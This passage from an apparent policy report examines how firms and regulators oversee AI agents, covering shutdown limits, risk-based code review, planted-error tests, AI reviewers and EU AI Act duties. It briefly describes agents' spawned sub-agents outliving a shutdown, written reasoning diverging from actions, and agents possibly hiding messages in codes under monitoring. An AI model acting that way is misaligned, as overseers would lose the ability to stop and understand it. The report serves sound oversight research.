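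Niu also suggests that automated administration can keep failures from becoming public. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing, which made it hard for their complaints to get through. Robodebt was much simpler than an AI agent, but it shows how automation can block the complaints that fire-alarm oversight depends on.

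Niu compared ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a government's score for online services rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability that a public database recorded any AI incident in that country the next year was about ten percentage points lower. The score had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

Niu calls these results suggestive, which may overstate their strength. The main estimate misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the version that passes it uses only six countries. Niu concedes that governments that are better at preventing failures would produce the same pattern. It is also unclear why better online government services would hide the AI failures of private companies. The argument about drafting is more convincing than these statistics.

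### Switching an agent off

Some firms may be unable to stop an agent quickly, even though they do not face the veto that keeps Congress from ending an emergency. The consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business executives and government officials in 25 countries. *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the chief executives said their organizations could shut down an agent immediately if something went wrong. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 41% of respondents let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their agents.

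The survey is imperfect evidence because chief executives may not know what their engineers can switch off, and a consulting firm can gain clients by finding weak controls. It is still a reason to doubt that every firm can use its authority over its agents.

Reid and colleagues describe how a shutdown can fail when an agent has started other agents to do parts of its task, because these can keep running after the first one stops. If a customer or supplier also uses agents, the firm has no authority over those. Control over a single agent can also be divided. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the power to end an agent's authority to act for someone from the power to stop it running. A customer may hold the first power and a vendor the second.

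Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. For example, a firm that can restore deleted files from a backup still cannot take back an email that a customer has read.

The most lasting obstacle to withdrawing an agent is that somebody has to do its work. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and that organizations need a plan for it. The FAA could resume issuing airworthiness certificates because it had inspectors who knew how. A firm that no longer employs people who can do an agent's job keeps the formal right to withdraw the agent, but doing so may harm the firm more than tolerating the agent's mistakes. How quickly firms could resume such work by hand is unknown.

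### Reasons not to look

Members of Congress could avoid blame by never voting on an emergency. Managers have no public vote to avoid, and an agent that damages the business may cost them their jobs, so they have more reason to look for problems. However, the people who check an agent are often the ones who want its work finished. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users must oversee the agent while pursuing their own goals. Every fault they find delays them. Boeing's designees had a similar conflict.

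Firms may also be able to shift the blame. Passi and Singh, like Niu, use the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they had little power to control. If a firm names an employee as the overseer of an agent, it can say that a human approved every decision, which gives it less reason to find out whether that person could check them. The employee also has a reason to go along with the agent. Niu argues that someone who overrides the system and is wrong bears the full blame, while someone who follows it can point to its reliability.

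None of this research measures how often firms deliberately avoid checking their agents' work. Outsiders can't easily tell a firm that prefers not to know from one that is overwhelmed, since both leave most of that work unread. The overwhelmed firm would probably use better checking tools if it had them, while the other would probably find reasons not to.

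## Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

A remedy can restore a principal's ability to judge an agent's work, or it can only add a step where someone is supposed to judge it. The FAA took back the step of issuing certificates for the 737 MAX, but it still certified the aircraft that later lost its door plug.

The remedies from the earlier cases compare as follows:

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | How it fails |
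|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent expert staff | Mixed: one study links a well-staffed Congress to fewer executive orders, but presidents may have switched to memoranda | High, every year | A new majority cuts it within months |
| Independent audit bodies | Fairly good at finding problems, as GAO did with the border fence | High, but spread over many subjects | Nobody acts on the findings |
| Expiry dates | Poor where the agent can renew (the Iran emergency dates from 1979), little tested where it cannot | Low | The agent renews its own authority |
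| Triage by specialists | Good for sorting (the Brexit sift sent 81 instruments to a vote), unclear for results | Low | Those who receive the warning can change little |
| Outside complaints | Good where people know who harmed them, as with the tariff lawsuits | Low for the principal, high for the complainant | The harm comes first, or nobody notices it |
| Staged return of authority | One case: the FAA and Boeing took turns for ten months | Moderate, temporary | Both sides miss the same defects |
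| Scheduled practice | Indirect: pilots had most trouble with skills they no longer practised | Moderate, permanent | People practise the wrong skill or skip it |

Expert staff and auditors did the most to give principals knowledge they had lacked. An advantage of auditors is that newcomers can use them immediately, as new legislators in California did after term limits. But auditors can't make principals willing to act, as Michigan's neglected audit reports show.

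The principal learns nothing from an expiry date, but it makes the agent's authority lapse by default, as spending authority does. Ending that authority then requires neither an expert nor a majority, provided that the agent can't renew it.

Triage in the British Parliament did more to restore a procedure than a capacity, because MPs still could not amend the instruments the specialists selected. Staged return and scheduled practice mainly preserve the principal's existing ability, which probably takes less effort than rebuilding it later.

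The most promising combination is an independent auditor with delegated authority that lapses unless the principal renews it. The auditor keeps the principal informed, and the authority expires even if the principal lacks the will to act. None of the cases tested the two together.

### Borrowing from administrative law

Caputo suggests applying administrative law, which keeps expert agencies in check, to AI systems that help to govern other AI, for example by setting the level of risk at which a company must test a model thoroughly. He draws on five parts of the law:

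- **Deference.** Chevron deference, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024, gave agencies too much freedom to interpret their own powers, in the Court's view. By analogy, an AI system should not have the final say on what its own instructions allow.
- **Limits on delegation.** Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. An AI system would get a specific task with clear limits. People would make or closely supervise the most serious decisions, such as the rules for autonomous AI in the military.
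- **Reasons.** A court that can't tell whether an agency's decision is right can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, which lawyers call hard-look review. An AI system would have to explain its decisions and follow an established process.
- **Public participation.** As agencies do with comments on planned rules, an AI system would have to take people's views into account and respond to them.
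- **Reliance on expertise.** A legislature that tried to do all its agencies' work would stop functioning as a legislature. This is an argument for delegating, and it demands nothing more of the AI system.

In the testing example, an AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, and an accountable person would accept or reject it.

Caputo concedes that administrative law fits AI badly in many areas but does not say which. The duty to give reasons is probably one of them, because an AI system's explanation of its own work may be wrong. Caputo hopes that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or studying its internal workings, will give people better guarantees than courts get from agencies. However, Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match what the model does, and that monitoring may push agents to communicate in hidden codes.

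Hard-look review also depends on a judge outside the agency and somebody with a reason to sue. A firm's AI agents usually face neither, and an agent that takes thousands of actions a day cannot invite comments on each one. The analogy therefore works better for deciding what to delegate than for checking an agent's daily work.

### Sorting review by stakes

Reid and colleagues would let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send irreversible, unusual or high-impact ones to people. Tomašev and colleagues add that the system should stop or call a person when an irreversible and critical task fails, but can reassign a failed task that is reversible. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, would also consider how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it.

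*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to approve some code changes without human review. An AI-written change typically qualifies only if a statistical model rates its risk as low and an AI reviewer is highly confident that it is safe. Some automated sources also need a 60-day record without a production incident. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released about 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes.

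That rate is weak evidence for the system's checks, because the system handles the safest changes and we would expect few incidents even if the checks added nothing. Meta also relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. This is incremental delegation, though Meta tracked incidents and reversals and can pause the system. Adams and colleagues also warn that engineers may learn less about the code as automation expands, because they learn about it by reviewing each other's work.

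This example shows how much sorting by risk could help. A team can review 200 changes a week, but its agents produce 2,000, of which 40 are faulty. Every change takes equally long to review, and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty changes they read. The riskiest tenth of the changes contains 60% of the faulty ones. Adams and colleagues use the 60% figure to illustrate how a risk score works and do not present it as a measured result.

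| What the team reads each week | Faulty changes read | Caught | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 4 | 2.8 | 37.2 |
| The riskiest 200 | 24 | 16.8 | 23.2 |
| The riskiest 180 and 20 others at random | about 22 | about 15 | about 25 |

The team could also skim all 2,000 changes, giving each a tenth of the usual time. If reviewers' catch rate fell in proportion, to 7%, they would again catch 2.8.

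Sorting catches six times as many faults as random reading, but more than half of the faults still get through. The team also never looks at the other 1,800 changes, so if agents began making a new kind of mistake that was scored as safe, nobody would know. The team could test the score by using 20 of its weekly reads on a random sample of those changes, though it would catch about 1.5 fewer faults a week. The sample should turn up about seven faults in a year, and finding 20 would show that the score had become less reliable. This warning would be slow, and a faster one would need a larger sample.

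In the example, all faults are equally harmful. A team that accounts for how harmful a fault would be would also read changes that are unlikely to be wrong but could, for instance, delete customers' data if they were.

### Planted errors

The 70% catch rate is also an assumption, and a team that never measures it can misread its results. If the rate halved, reviewers of the riskiest 200 changes would catch about eight faults a week instead of 17, so the agents would seem to have improved.

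Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. In their example, ten planted errors a week would take up 5% of the team's capacity, and after ten weeks the team would know its catch rate to within about nine percentage points. They also suggest using real past cases to compare what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what a careful examination finds when there is plenty of time.

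Reviewers' impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. In a controlled study of 36 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants were often highly confident while missing hidden defects in an agent's programming work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

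Tests should also cover what happens after a reviewer rejects an action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether a rejection blocks every route to the action and whether a modified action needs new approval. Its author's own approval queue failed this audit. The work also warns against tests that let a bad action reach the live system.

Testing reviewers with planted errors measures only their capacity for oversight, and it can overstate that capacity if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Nobody seems to have shown that firms using these tests oversee their agents better in the long run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI consists of artificial tasks or conceptual arguments, with little evidence from real work.

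### A review budget that grows with the agents

If the agents in the example produced 4,000 changes a week with the same share of faults, a team reading 200 of them at random would still catch 2.8 faults, but the number of faults released would rise from 37 to 77.

Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the firm must slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Like an expiry date, this limit changes what happens by default, so a shortage of reviewers delays the work instead of letting it through unread. Reviewers can still clear the queue by approving faster, so Reid and colleagues would also track how long they spend on each item, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch.

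A team needs to know more than an agent's accuracy to set its review budget. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 2,000 changes a week, that would be 784 or 592 reviews, several times what the team can do.

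Without a limit, review can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, a software analytics vendor, in which the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. It estimates that people examine at most 0.0001% of agent activity this way. The figure covers monitoring for harmful behaviour and excludes engineers' checks of their own agents' code.

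### AI reviewers

Having a second AI system review the first one's work is far cheaper than hiring people to do it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three current Claude models 90 code changes that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong when judged more strictly. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected two of the 35 correct ones, for about 12 cents a review.

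Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product relies on AI review, so they had little reason to make AI review look bad. But the test may have been too harsh, because for 32 of the 55 changes marked wrong, the stricter tests may have checked for things the original request didn't require.

If the same error rates held for the 1,800 changes that the team in the example leaves unread, the AI reviewer would stop about nine of the 16 faults for about $216 a week. It would also reject about 100 good changes, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly all the changes are good. Having people examine every rejection would use up more than half of their 200 weekly reviews.

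Asking the same model again seems to help little. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews, it gave the same verdict every time. They also gave all three models two other wrong changes at three levels of effort, and the models accepted them in all 18 reviews. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) could not test for shared blind spots because public records rarely show which model wrote or reviewed the code. It proposes planting known defects and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code with reviewers that use an unrelated one.

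A person who reads only the AI reviewer's verdict now depends on a second agent for information. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same difficulty in chains of agents, where the principal can't watch the last agent directly and must judge how well the middle agent monitors it. They suggest that a trusted outsider certify the monitoring. The FAA had a similar arrangement with Boeing's designees, and it failed partly because the designees were not independent enough.

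Unlike human reviewers, AI reviewers can be tested on thousands of planted errors at little cost. But people still have to know what a realistic error looks like and read a random sample of what the AI reviewers approve.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to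 this rule for police and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use a high-risk AI system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organizations must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. An agent that writes ordinary business software would usually fall outside both groups. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organizations must now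 support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

The act calls for capacity (competence, authority and support) as well as a procedure. But the provider bears the duty concerning automation bias, while the organization using the system decides how much work each overseer gets. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this uneven division of responsibility in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Overseers may also be unable to do what such rules require. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the tasks the policies gave them.

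Neither article sets a maximum workload or requires anyone to measure how many errors an overseer catches. If a company gave one trained reviewer a stop button and 2,000 decisions a week, a regulator could object that the reviewer lacked the "necessary support", but could not cite a number from either article.
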